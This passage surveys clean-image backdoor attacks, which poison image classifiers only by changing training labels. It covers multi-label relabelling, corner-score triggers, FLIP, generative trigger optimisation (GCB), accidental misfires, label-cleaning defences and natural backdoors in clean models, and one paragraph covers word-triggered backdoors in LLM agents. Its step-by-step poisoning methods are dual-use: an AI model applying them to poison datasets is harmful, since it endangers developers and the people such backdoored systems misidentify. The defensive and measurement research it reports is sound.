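This leaves the attacker with two options, and researchers have made both work. The attacker can find a feature that some of the photographs already share and relabel those photographs, or choose false labels that make a network respond to a pattern that no training image contains.

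### Relabelling scenes that contain several objects

*Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) attacks multi-label models, which list everything they recognise in a photograph. For each training photograph, the annotator marks every category as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The trigger is a combination of categories, such as a person, a car and a traffic light. Whenever all three are present, the attacker changes the 1 for "traffic light" to a 0. The model learns to leave out the traffic light in scenes with people and cars. In two variants, the attacker adds a label for an object that isn't there, such as a truck, or replaces one label with another.

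COCO has 80 categories, which gives 2⁸⁰ combinations. The attacker first discards combinations of many categories, because few photographs contain them. Next, they keep combinations that appear in a suitable share of the training photographs, since they can't add photographs. They then pick one that would do serious harm. To keep the false annotations plausible, they remove a category that is only loosely related to the others, or add one that is closely related.

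Triggers that combine fewer object categories also work better. When Chen and colleagues poisoned 280 photographs for each of five triggers, the attack success rate fell as the triggers grew from two categories to six. Photographs with only some of the trigger's objects keep their correct annotations, and a longer combination has more of these partial matches, which train the model to answer correctly.

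In the main tests, the trigger on COCO was a person, a car and a traffic light. The attack poisoned 1.5% of the training photographs, and the traffic light disappeared. On two smaller collections, VOC 2007 and VOC 2012, the trigger was a person and a car, the attack poisoned 5% of the photographs, and the car disappeared. Mean average precision is a standard score for multi-label models, where 100 is perfect.

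| Dataset and model | Mean average precision, no backdoor | Mean average precision, backdoor | Errors on trigger photographs, no backdoor | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007, ML-Decoder | 95.2 | 93.7 | 9.4% | 88.1% |
| VOC 2007, ML-GCN | 90.8 | 89.9 | 23.6% | 93.8% |
| VOC 2012, ML-Decoder | 95.0 | 93.5 | 10.4% | 85.5% |
| VOC 2012, ML-GCN | 90.1 | 89.2 | 27.8% | 85.0% |
| COCO, ML-Decoder | 90.0 | 89.5 | 9.6% | 89.1% |
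| COCO, ML-GCN | 82.6 | 82.3 | 36.6% | 96.1% |

Nobody edited the test photographs. The ASR counts only photographs that the unpoisoned model annotated correctly, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate it. The 98% in the paper's abstract is the highest value that any model reached during training. The table instead gives the ASR of the model versions with the best mean average precision, which a developer would be more likely to keep.

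### Scoring one corner of the image

An ordinary classifier gives each image one label, so a combination of labels can't be the trigger. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* instead uses the weighted sum of corner pixels described earlier. For the bottom right corner of an image X, the score is

g(X) = Σᵢ K ⊙ Xᵢ.

Here Xᵢ is the corner square in colour channel i (red, green or blue), and K is a grid of weights the same size as the square. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. On CIFAR-10, the square is three pixels wide.

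The attacker ranks the training images by score and gives the top 5% the target label. Because the cut-off is based on rank, the attacker can relabel every image above it without exceeding the planned poison rate. Relabeling all of them matters because high-scoring images from other classes would weaken the backdoor if they kept their correct labels. The score is also simple enough for a network to learn.

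A weighted sum also makes it easy to calculate how to add the trigger to other images. The smallest change that raises the score by d adds a multiple of K to each colour channel, and its total size is

d / (√C × ‖K‖),

where C is the number of channels and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose ‖K‖ is 3 and a colour image is 4 points below the score the attacker wants. The change then has a size of 4 / (1.73 × 3), or about 0.77. The experiments limited the size to 1 to keep the change hard to see, so an image 6 points short, which needs about 1.15, can't get all the way there.

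The paper's two success rates cover different test images:

- The natural ASR covers unmodified images from other classes whose score is already above the cut-off.
- The manual ASR covers images from other classes that start below the cut-off, after the attacker has changed them.

| Dataset and network | Natural ASR | Manual ASR |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 89.9% | 48.2% |
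| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |

Both rates were about 10% before the attack. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked much more often on photographs that already had a high score than on photographs the attacker chose and edited. On MNIST, the opposite was true. When the attacker changed only 2% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the backdoor failed on most edited images but still usually worked on images with naturally high scores.

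The researchers optimised the weights in K so that a small edit would have more effect on the score. This raised the manual ASR but lowered the natural one, perhaps because the optimised pattern is more complicated and harder for the network to learn. They also acknowledge that heavy data augmentation, in which a developer trains on randomly altered copies of each image, might disrupt the attack. Cropping or flipping an image, for instance, changes what is in its bottom right corner.

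### Teaching a trigger that no training image contains

With FLIP, the method of Jha and colleagues, the attacker first creates a backdoor in the conventional way on their own computer, then looks for false labels that have the same effect. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* describes the method in three steps:

1. The attacker stamps a pattern onto some images in a private copy of the dataset, gives them the target label, and trains "expert" networks on the result. They record how the experts' weights change during training.
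2. They return to the unaltered images and adjust the labels until a network trained on them follows a similar path. At this stage the labels are soft, meaning that each image has a number for every class.
3. They convert the soft labels into ordinary ones. For each image, they take the highest number for any wrong class and subtract the number for the correct class. They then relabel the images with the largest differences, giving each one its highest-scoring wrong class.

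Suppose the soft label for a photograph of a truck is 1.2 for "truck" and 2.0 for "deer". The "deer" value minus the "truck" value is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. For another truck with 2.5 for "truck" and 0.5 for "deer", the difference is −2.0. The attacker would relabel the first truck as a deer long before the second.

FLIP works because each training step depends on the images and labels together. False labels on clean images can move the weights in roughly the same direction as stamped images would. Dao and colleagues used a similar idea in gradient matching, but they altered the photographs and kept the labels correct.

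*Space Over Statistic* reran the attack on CIFAR-10 with false labels on 1,500 images, or 3% of the training set. The network classified 99.7% of test trucks with a faint wave pattern as deer, close to the 99.8% that Jha and colleagues reported. Clean accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 92.6% for a network trained on correct labels. Of the relabelled images, 1,297 were trucks, and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer", although the method does not require this. A second trigger, a small corner patch, had an ASR of only 32.4% instead of the published 99.9%, but the rerun put the patch in one corner, while the original study put it in four.

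An attacker who supplies soft labels, as in knowledge distillation, can skip the conversion in the third step. Jha and colleagues report that this makes the attack even stronger.

### Searching for a feature that is easy to learn

A naturally occurring trigger generally costs more clean accuracy as the attacker changes more labels. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, try to reduce this cost by finding a feature that a network can learn from very few examples. Their method, Generative Clean-Image Backdoors (GCB), looks for a feature that meets three conditions:

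- Existence: some real training images already have the feature, because the attacker can't add it.
- Separability: a network can easily distinguish images with the feature from images without it.
- Irrelevancy: the feature interferes as little as possible with recognising the class. A bluish tint could appear on trucks and frogs alike, whereas antlers would be a poor choice because they help to identify deer.

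The attacker trains three networks together. The generator, G, takes an image x, its correct label y and a code c, which is 0 or 1, where 1 means "with the trigger". It produces a modified image x̂ = G(x, c, y). The discriminator, D, takes an image and a label and estimates the probability that the image is real. The recogniser, Q, takes a generated image and its label and estimates which code the generator used.

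Feedback from the discriminator makes the generated images realistic, which helps meet the existence condition. In the theoretical version, code 1 occurs at the planned poison rate, say 1%. If the generated images as a whole match the real ones, and the two codes produce clearly different images, then about 1% of real images must look like those generated with code 1.

The recogniser's feedback promotes separability, because the recogniser can identify the code only if the generator makes the two versions different. For irrelevancy, the attacker gives all three networks the correct label and draws the code at random, independently of the label. This pushes the generator toward a variation found within each class, such as the difference between light and dark trucks.

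The combined objective is

min over G and Q, max over D:  E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x̂, y))] − λ E[log Q(c | x̂, y)],

where E stands for the average over training images and random codes. The discriminator's training increases the first two terms by giving real images high probabilities and generated ones low probabilities. The generator's training works against this by making generated images look real. The third term is a penalty for failing to identify the code. If the recogniser gives the correct code a probability of 0.9, the penalty before weighting is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. If it can only guess, the penalty is −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

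λ is the weight on this penalty, and Xu and colleagues set it to 0.25 for CIFAR-10. Lower values reduced the ASR substantially, while high values left more visible flaws in the generated images.

### From a score to 225 false labels

After training, the attacker applies the recogniser to the real images and calculates a score for each:

s(x, y) = Q(1 | x, y) − Q(0 | x, y).

If the recogniser gives code 1 a probability of 0.8 and code 0 a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6. The attacker relabels the highest-scoring images outside the target class.

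CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, of which 5,000 belong to the target class. Xu and colleagues calculate the poison rate as a share of the other 45,000, so a rate of 0.5% means 225 false labels. That is 0.45% of the whole training set and less than a sixth of the 1,500 labels in the FLIP experiment.

The paper gives two different attack success rates for GCB on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 0.5%. The introduction gives 97.9%, while the ablation table, which shows the effect of removing parts of the method, gives 100% for the complete version. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but either figure means that the attack almost always works on this dataset. The ablation table also gives 100% at a poison rate of 1%, or 450 labels, and 98.5% at 0.1%, or 45 labels. A separate table comparing network designs gives 100% at 1% for the default network.

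The smallest poison rate is much less effective on CIFAR-100, where the ASR in the ablation table is 96.7% at a 1% poison rate, 92.1% at 0.5% and 45.9% at 0.1%. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and the attack may need more than about 50 false labels to work reliably there.

In the ablation table, at a 1% poison rate on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell to 9.0% without the discriminator. The researchers think the generator trained without it exploited weaknesses in the recogniser and produced changes that carried no signal for other networks. Without the recogniser's term, the ASR was 42.9%, but that version relabelled the darkest images, so it tests only one hand-picked trigger.

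Removing the correct labels from the three networks hardly changed the ASR, which was 98.9%, but the generator then tended to turn every image into much the same pattern. To measure this, Xu and colleagues passed the whole dataset through the generator, kept the correct labels and trained new networks. The new networks' accuracy was 91.2% with the full method and 14.3% when the generator was trained without the correct labels. Networks trained and tested on ordinary images reached 93.9%. The full method therefore keeps most of the information that identifies the class, although the researchers point out that this doesn't prove the trigger is independent of it.

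The attacker doesn't choose the trigger. In most of the classification datasets, the trigger was a difference in colour, sometimes combined with position or contrast. In handwritten digits, it was stroke thickness, and in portraits, it was background colour. In a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by colour, it was the borders that surround some pictures. Changing a training setting could also change the trigger from a colour to a frame. A person could name many of these features, so they are closer to semantic triggers than the corner score is.

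### What the mathematical bound guarantees

Xu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the attack's success:

ASR ≥ 1 − δ − ε.

This formula involves two groups of images. The first contains real images that the scoring rule would select for relabelling, including ones that aren't in the training set. The second contains images that the generator has altered with code 1. The symbol δ is the share of the first group that the trained model fails to assign to the target class.

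The symbol ε denotes the total variation distance between the two groups. This is the largest difference, over all sets of images, between the probability that a random member of one group belongs to the set and the probability that a random member of the other group does. It is 0 if the groups have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap.

To prove this, let A be the set of images that the model assigns to the target class. An image from the first group belongs to A with probability 1 − δ. By the definition of ε, the probability for an image from the second group is at most ε lower. For example, if δ is 0.03 and ε is 0.05, the ASR is at least 92%.

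The bound applies to any trained model, but it doesn't show that δ or ε is small, and it doesn't cover clean accuracy. The researchers' description of the attack suggests that ε might be large. They call the trigger asymmetric because the relabelled photographs show the feature weakly and the generated images show it strongly. If the two groups differed so much that ε was 0.6, the bound would guarantee an ASR of only 37%, even with δ at 0.03. The measured rates near 100% would then depend on the network responding to a stronger form of the feature than it was trained on, which the bound doesn't address.

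### Unaltered in training, altered in use

GCB leaves every training image unchanged, but the attacker still has to alter the image that activates the backdoor. Its ASR is measured only on images that have gone through the generator. In Chen and colleagues' attack, by contrast, an unedited street scene activates the backdoor. This matters because an attacker can't run the scene in front of someone else's camera through a generator.

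The generator also needs a label for what the image shows. In their tests, Xu and colleagues supplied the true label, such as "truck" for a photograph of a truck. An attacker preparing one photograph by hand could easily do the same, but would have to estimate the labels to alter thousands of unsorted images. The researchers did not test how many attacks would fail because of wrong estimates.

GCB's attack success rate (ASR) is what *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* calls a manual ASR. Its natural ASR would correspond to 1 − δ, the share of unmodified images with the feature that the model assigns to the target class, and could be considerably lower. On CIFAR-10, the success rate on generated test images approached 100% after four passes through the training data, while the rate on the relabelled training photographs rose more slowly.

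| Attack | Labels changed, share of training set | ASR on unmodified images | ASR on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, COCO | 1.5% | 89.1–96.1% | – |
| *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 62.7–89.9% | 39.1–48.2% |
| FLIP, rerun on CIFAR-10 | 3% | – | 99.7% |
| GCB, CIFAR-10 | 0.45% | – | 97.9% or 100% |

Xu and colleagues describe the corner attack as ineffective, with an ASR below 50% on CIFAR-10, but that is true only of the manual rate. For an attacker who wants errors on unedited photographs, the evidence is better for the corner attack than for GCB.

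### How much the attacker has to know

Labelling contractors often divide a dataset among many workers, so one worker may see only a small part of it. Xu and colleagues tested an attacker who could see and relabel images from only 10% of the training set. GCB had an ASR of 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 20.4% and 1.3% for FLIP. Training the three GCB networks took at most two hours on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor.

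The attacker also may not know which network the company will train. Jha and colleagues report that FLIP tolerates limited knowledge of the design, but Xu and colleagues disagree. In their tests, FLIP's ASR was 86.3% on a network similar to the experts and 3.4% on a vision transformer, while GCB reached 100% on both. Part of the disagreement may come from the task, since Xu and colleagues required FLIP to send images from all the other classes to the target, whereas the rerun in *Space Over Statistic* required this only for trucks.

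GCB's advantage is smaller for multi-label models. On VOC 2007, its average ASR was 67.5%, below the 87.5% of Chen and colleagues' attack. However, the older attack reduced precision on its target category to 74.8, compared with 93.5 for GCB. Similarly, when FLIP targeted a single class on CIFAR-10, accuracy on that class fell by as much as 13.3%, while average accuracy fell by only 1.7%. A developer who checked each class separately could notice either loss.

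### Could the developer find the false labels?

Every poisoned example in these attacks has a wrong label that a person could spot, but with 225 false labels among 50,000, a check of 1,000 random images would find only four or five. Chen and colleagues argue that a developer would struggle to distinguish malicious labels from ordinary mistakes, and cite a claim that 30% of a Google dataset of emotions is badly mislabelled.

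Checking each class separately would make the pattern clearer. All 225 images now carry the target label, so they make up 4.3% of the 5,225 images in that class. A sample of 500 images from the class would contain about 22 of them, which would look suspicious if other classes had far fewer errors. Checking every class takes a lot of work in a dataset with many classes, and a careful attacker could change fewer labels.

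Developers can also use training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels. Self-paced learning starts with examples that the model fits easily and adds harder ones later. DivideMix separates out examples that the model fits poorly and ignores their given labels. Bootstrap training partly replaces the given label with the model's prediction. Xu and colleagues tested these and two other methods against GCB and a version of FLIP with an optimised trigger. The table shows the ASR.

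| Training method | GCB, CIFAR-10 | GCB, CIFAR-100 | FLIP version, CIFAR-10 | FLIP version, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 96.7% | 78.2% | 64.9% |
| Self-paced learning | 100% | 78.2% | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Perturbation-robust learning | 100% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 47.9% |
| Bootstrap | 100% | 93.9% | 14.3% | 94.4% |
| DivideMix | 100% | 86.7% | 24.4% | 64.5% |
| MentorMix | 100% | 92.7% | 35.6% | 80.3% |

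None of the five methods affected GCB on CIFAR-10. They lowered its ASR somewhat on CIFAR-100, so the paper's statement that ASR stays near 100% under all of them is true only for CIFAR-10. Several methods weakened FLIP on CIFAR-10, but two of them made it stronger on CIFAR-100.

Xu and colleagues suggest that these methods fail because they assume random errors, whereas GCB's false labels follow a consistent rule that the network can learn. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the network was slow to fit the relabelled photographs, and self-paced learning and DivideMix are supposed to set such examples aside. Perhaps the generated images exaggerate the feature so much that even a weakly learned association is enough to trigger the backdoor.

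The researchers also tested CleanLab, which uses a model's predicted probabilities to find likely labelling errors. CleanLab couldn't isolate the false labels because the model was about as confident in them as in many correct ones, and sometimes more confident. The researchers say this result applies only to the model, data and settings they tested, and doesn't show that every kind of label cleaning must fail.

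For multi-label models, *Defending against Clean-Image Backdoor Attack in Multi-Label Classification* (2024) proposes another defense, based on differences in how the network's weights converge during training.

### Checking labels with a model that never saw them

Many methods search for false labels using a model trained on those same labels. By the end of training, that model may represent a truck mislabelled as a deer much as it represents a real deer. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) tested how much this matters for FLIP. One of its checks finds the 20 images most similar to a given image and counts how many have a different label. In this check, the paper changed only the network that measured similarity.

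Each version's score is the probability that it rates a random false label as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. For an attack that makes the network classify dogs as cats, the check scored 0.546 with the poisoned model and 0.967 with DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels. It scored 0.995 with a network of the same design as the victim's, trained on correct labels. A real defender wouldn't have those labels, but the comparison shows that the poisoned labels caused the poisoned model's low score.

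The paper's best check on the original attacks uses DINOv2 to turn each image into 384 numbers, called features. It averages the features of all images with the same label, discards the fifth of the class that is farthest from the average, and averages the rest again. An image is suspicious if it is closer to another class's average than to its own. If a picture labelled "deer" has a similarity of 0.62 to the truck average and 0.35 to the deer average, its score is the difference, 0.27.

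The researchers deleted suspicious images and retrained the network. For the attack on trucks, deleting 2,981 images lowered the ASR from 99.7% to 0.2% and raised clean accuracy to 92.2%. SPECTRE, a defence that FLIP's creators recommend, lowered the ASR to 1.0% but deleted 10,000 images. The attack on dogs was harder to remove. Its ASR was 24.3% after the new check and 51.3% after SPECTRE. On two other pairs of similar classes, the attack also kept about a quarter of its success.

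CleanLab did worse on FLIP even with DINOv2's features. On the dog images, its score for distinguishing false labels from correct ones was slightly higher than the best check's (0.959 against 0.951). But when each method deleted the same number of images, the retrained network's ASR was 67.3% with CleanLab and 25.7% with the other check. The score reflects the ranking of all 50,000 images, while a developer deletes only those at the top. Xu and colleagues similarly compared confidence scores in their CleanLab test, but they did not report how a model retrained on the cleaned data behaved.

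An attacker who knows about the check can choose false labels that look less suspicious. With the dog images, the best check then found only 1.4% of the false labels. But avoiding the check also weakened the attack. In a related test, the ASR was about 24% after the developer deleted 5% of the data, and only four or five points higher without any deletion. The researchers warn that a more capable attacker could do better.

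All of these tests used CIFAR-10, whose everyday objects DINOv2 already recognises well, so the check might work less well on medical scans or satellite images. It might also help against GCB, because a model trained without the labels can still recognise a mislabelled, oddly coloured truck as a truck. Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results offer some support for this. One defence that first learns image features without labels lowered GCB's ASR to 1.3%, and another that uses CLIP, a separately trained image model, lowered it to zero.

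## How often do natural triggers fire by accident?

An attacker who changes only labels needs a feature that already appears in enough of the training photographs. That feature will also appear in later photographs taken by people who know nothing about the attack. If one of those photographs sets off the backdoor, this is an accidental activation, or misfire.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* explains why the attacker needs a feature that is neither too common nor too rare. Its example is an attacker who relabels pictures taken on cloudy days. If there are too many to relabel them all, the ones that keep their correct labels weaken the backdoor. If there are too few, the network may memorise them instead of learning what they have in common.

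Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) face the same conflict in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, another version of their study of jeans and fences. They looked for widespread objects, which are also the most likely to cause misfires. They excluded people and body parts for this reason but kept jeans, which are also common, and they acknowledge that judging whether a trigger is viable is subjective.

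### How much accuracy do misfires cost?

Misfires on ordinary test images lower clean accuracy by roughly

L ≈ (1 − t) × q × r.

Here t is the target class's share of the test set, q is the share of the other images that contain the trigger, and r is the share of those trigger-containing images that set off the backdoor. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images in ten equal classes, so 9,000 are outside the target class. If 2% of those 9,000 contain the trigger (180 images) and 90% of the 180 set off the backdoor, the model makes 162 errors and loses 1.6 percentage points of accuracy.

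| Share of non-target images with the trigger | Misfires in the test set | Accuracy lost | Misfires per million non-target images in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 162 | 1.6 points | 18,000 |
| 0.5% | about 41 | 0.4 points | 4,500 |
| 0.1% | about 8 | 0.08 points | 900 |

The formula slightly overstates the loss, because an unpoisoned model would also get some of these images wrong.

A developer won't notice eight extra errors. If a model's true accuracy is 93%, its measured accuracy on random sets of 10,000 images typically varies by about 0.26 percentage points, which is three times the loss in the last row. But a system that processes a million non-target images at the same rates will misfire about 900 times. The trigger may also be more common in deployment than in the test set. Sunglasses, for example, are more common in summer pictures from an outdoor camera than in office portraits.

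### Do measured losses follow the formula?

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* measures r directly, as the natural attack success rate, and reports 89.9% for one network on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 5%. If about 5% of the test images have the trigger, the formula gives 405 misfires and a loss of four points. At a poison rate of 2%, the loss would be at most 1.6 points, unless r were higher. The paper describes the drop in accuracy between these two poison rates as quite slight, but a drop of more than two points could make a developer suspicious.

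Xu and colleagues also link higher poison rates to larger losses of accuracy. They explain that test images come from the same source as training images, so some also have the feature that the relabelled images share. But they note that the loss doesn't have to equal the poison rate, because it depends on the rule the network learns. For their own attack, which can work at a poison rate of 0.1%, they report an average loss of 0.2 points. The formula predicts less than 0.1 points at that rate, though ordinary variation between training runs could explain such a small difference.

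A loss of accuracy may also be unrelated to misfires. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, FLIP often lowered accuracy by more than eight points when its ASR exceeded 50%. FLIP's trigger is an artificial pattern that ordinary photographs don't contain, so the false labels themselves probably caused this loss by blurring the boundaries between classes.

The formula also leaves out images that set off the backdoor without containing the intended trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in 0.1% of images and sets off the backdoor 90% of the time, but the network has learned a slightly broader rule that also matches 0.1% of the remaining images. Per million images, these images would add about 1,000 misfires to the 900 caused by the trigger itself.

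### Other objects and other people

Objects other than the intended trigger can activate a backdoor very often. In 2020, Wenger and colleagues tested backdoors trained on a bandana against 26 other accessories, and more than half of these activated the backdoors over 50% of the time. The classifier would therefore often misidentify a person wearing one of those as the target.

Sunglasses seemed much more specific, since other pairs rarely activated the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues traced this to three volunteers who wore ordinary eyeglasses in the correctly labelled training photographs, from which the network learned that glasses alone don't identify the target. When the researchers left those volunteers out, all 15 pairs they tested activated the backdoor every time.

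Dao and colleagues treat accidental activation as a main limitation of their clean-label attack, and took 8,104 extra photographs to study it. The backdoor is meant to work only when one particular employee wears the trigger. When other volunteers wore it, the network identified them as the target between 12.5% and 13.9% of the time. Objects that looked like the trigger also activated the backdoor, at a rate of 50.8% for a fake beard but only 0.7% for sunglasses. These tests show that accidental activation happens, but they don't measure how often it would happen among the public, because Dao and colleagues chose the look-alikes by their own judgement.

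Averages like these can also hide large differences between people. With ten volunteers, there are eight besides the employee and the target. An average of 12.5% could mean that the network misidentifies each of the eight occasionally, or that it misidentifies one of them every time and the others never.

Berta and colleagues found a broader kind of misfire in their mystery-shopping experiments, where the trigger is a whole category of images from outside the task, such as fish added to the truck class. When they showed the poisoned models foreign images from other categories, many models tended to put these in the poisoned class too, almost as if it had become a general class for anything unfamiliar. Clean models also favoured some classes for foreign images, so a tester would need to compare the two kinds of model.

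The ordinary test set contains neither these images nor the planted category, so the misfires don't lower clean accuracy. But a deployed camera may see many things outside the model's classes.

### What makes a trigger more specific?

The simplest way to reduce misfires is to choose a rarer feature, since halving q halves the number of misfires. But the attacker will then have fewer training examples and, if the attack relies on untouched photographs, fewer chances for it to work.

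A combination of features can be rare even when each one is common. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks (2025)*, which first appeared at a conference in 2021, describes a face recognition backdoor that requires two items. The backdoor fired on 99.95% of images with both items and 1.2% of images with only one. If each item appeared independently in 2% of portraits, both would appear together in 0.04%. At those rates, a million portraits would produce about 400 misfires from images with both items and about 470 from images with only one. Images with only one item could therefore cause more than half the misfires, even though the backdoor rarely fires on them.

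*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models with backdoors that respond to particular words. Of 5,000 ordinary queries, 0.8% to 1.2% activated the backdoor by accident when the trigger was one word, and 0.2% to 0.3% did when it was two. Longer triggers also worked more reliably when the attacker used them.

In Chen and colleagues' label-only attack, by contrast, longer combinations lowered the attack success rate, because the attacker had to rely on existing photographs and fewer of them contained every feature in the combination. An attacker who can write or edit training examples doesn't face this shortage.

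The third way to make a trigger specific is to train the model on near misses with their correct labels, as happened by chance with Wenger and colleagues' eyeglass wearers. Dao and colleagues did this deliberately by adding what they call repel terms to the attacker's objective. When the attacker calculates how to alter the target's photographs, these terms penalise changes that would make the network misidentify other people wearing the trigger. This reduced misfires on other people to 2.5–3.9% without lowering the ASR.

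Repel terms require the attacker to collect pictures of other people with the trigger, which may be difficult outside a laboratory. They also protect against accidental firing only for the kinds of people and objects the attacker thought to include. An attacker who can change labels but not add photographs has to rely on the dataset already containing suitable near misses.

### Misfires as a warning

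An attacker who wants to enter one building has good reason to avoid misfires. Dao and colleagues chose a backdoor that works for one person partly because innocent people who set off a more general one might report it. *FIGhost* also objects that physical triggers such as stickers and traffic cones affect every system that sees them, so the attacker can't easily control when the attack happens and may have to return to remove the object. With a natural trigger such as a car colour, there is nothing to remove. However, an attacker who wants widespread errors intends the misfires.

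Developers can look for misfires by checking which images a model wrongly assigns to each class. A model with 93% accuracy makes 700 errors on 10,000 images. If these are spread evenly over ten classes, each class receives 70 wrong images. The 162 misfires in the example with a 2% trigger would bring the target class's total to about 232, which should stand out. Eight misfires would raise it only to 78, so a developer would have to notice that eight of the images show green cars.

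Errors can also concentrate in the class that loses images, such as the category that Chen and colleagues' attack suppresses. Ordinary photographs often contain the combination that hides the object, so misfires probably cause most of the loss of precision in that category.

Checking accuracy class by class won't always reveal misfires. Xu and colleagues report that their attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 points in any class. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, the relabelled CIFAR-10 images came from all the other classes, with trucks only somewhat overrepresented. Misfires from such a backdoor would be spread across the classes in the same way. To find them, a developer would have to group the test images by the trigger feature without knowing what that feature is.

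### Harm to people who never meant to trigger anything

A small loss of accuracy can fall entirely on a few people. Suppose 40 colleagues wear the trigger sunglasses to work each day, and the door camera misidentifies 12.5% of them as the chief executive. Five people a day would enter under the chief executive's name. If the chief executive enters ten times a day, a third of the entries under that name would be false. The misidentified colleagues might receive access they never asked for, or face questions about why they had it.

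The people affected may share a trait they can't change. In the subpopulation attacks by Jagielski and colleagues, the extra errors fell on faces grouped by race and age. Someone in the targeted group can be misclassified without doing anything unusual. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* accordingly lists fairness, as well as robustness, among the things that such attacks endanger.

### Measuring misfires in ordinary images

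Few papers on image backdoors measure accidental activation on a large, unfiltered collection of images. Researchers usually report clean accuracy on a standard test set, which may contain only a handful of images with the trigger, or remove those images before testing. The tests on accessories and look-alikes are more informative about near misses, but researchers picked the objects and the people, so they can estimate how often the backdoor misfires when someone wears a bandana-like accessory, but not how often such people walk past a camera.

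A better test would use images from the place where the classifier will be used, including objects outside its classes. It would also need a second model trained on the same images with correct labels, to show which errors the backdoor causes. Testers could then inspect the images that only the backdoored model assigns to the target class, and record whether each contains the trigger, a near miss or neither. To estimate r, they would also need to find images where the trigger is present but doesn't fire.

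The collection would have to be large. Dao and colleagues took 8,104 extra photographs. At 900 misfires per million images, a random sample of that size would contain about seven misfires. Estimating the rate to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 384 misfires, or about 427,000 images. Testers should also train several copies of both models, because even two clean models disagree on some images.

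## Do models trained on clean data already have backdoors?

Comparing a suspect model with a clean one is less informative if the clean model has triggers of its own. Pictures of deer often show antlers, so a network trained on CIFAR-10 can learn that antlers are strong evidence of a deer. If someone pastes antlers onto a picture of a frog, the network may classify it as a deer. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, so pasting a tennis ball into a photograph of a sofa may likewise change the predicted class to "tennis ball".

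A natural backdoor is a feature that works like a trigger in a model nobody poisoned. The antlers are the clearer example, because a frog with antlers is still a frog and "deer" is wrong. The second photograph does contain a tennis ball, so "tennis ball" is arguably a correct answer.

### Searching clean models for triggers

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, systematically searched for natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models they had downloaded: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse program code. Half of the image classifiers were ImageNet models from PyTorch's official website, and the other half were CIFAR-10 models from popular public code repositories. A revised version of the study, by Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*,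 leaves out the two code models and calls the backdoors "inherent". Both versions report 315 backdoors, with at least one in every model.

For Tao and colleagues, a model has a backdoor, planted or natural, if it meets four conditions:

- The model is accurate on ordinary images.
- The trigger makes it answer with the target class.
- The same trigger works on most images from one class, or from all classes.
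- The trigger doesn't change how a person would classify the image.

A program can't easily test the fourth condition, so the researchers limited the size of the change instead. They took the limits from 20 kinds of published attack on poisoned models, 11 of them on images. For each kind, they looked for a trigger of the same form in clean models and counted it only if it was no larger than the attacker's trigger.

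For triggers that change pixels, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ,

where x is the original image, δ is a pattern, and m is a mask that sets how much of the pattern shows at each pixel. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the image and 240 in the pattern, and the mask is 0.25 there, the new brightness is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 240 = 135. For triggers that change the style of the whole image, one network converts the image into a set of features, a small adjustable layer alters them, and a second network turns the result back into an image.

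The search adjusts the trigger to make this total as small as possible:

(error in reaching the target class) + λk(d/β)ᵇ.

Here d is the size of the change, β is the limit, and λ, k and b are settings, with b greater than 1. The second term is negligible for small changes and grows steeply near the limit. With b = 10, (d/β)ᵇ is about 0.001 at half the limit and about 6 at 1.2 times the limit. Most searches needed only 100 images for a CIFAR-10 model or 300 for an ImageNet model.

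### How well the natural triggers work

Tao and colleagues searched one ImageNet classifier and found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image. When they added it to all 50,000 validation images, the classifier assigned 93.8% of them to the target class. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6% of the image.

The table gives results for six of the 11 kinds of image trigger, on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. For each model, the researchers tried five or six target classes and reported the highest ASR.

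| Planted attack that the search imitated | Average ASR on clean models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 88.3% | 75.9–95.5% |
| Reflection | 79.7% | 60.5–91.9% |
| Half of another image (composite) | 99.95% | 99.9–100% |
| Photo filter | 68.0% | 29.5–94.4% |
| Sunrise style | 89.8% | 74.1–98.1% |
| Slight warping | 31.5% | 18.9–46.4% |

The baseline is about 10%, because the tests include images of the target class. Even so, most kinds of planted backdoor seem to have a natural counterpart. Warping is the exception. Tao and colleagues say this is because such distortions don't occur in the real world, but that explanation is incomplete, since most of the optimised patches don't occur there either.

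The composite result is the least surprising. The search could replace half of each image because the planted attack does, and in one case the new half resembled part of an aeroplane. A person shown half an aeroplane joined to half a frog might well answer "aeroplane", so the trigger may fail the fourth condition.

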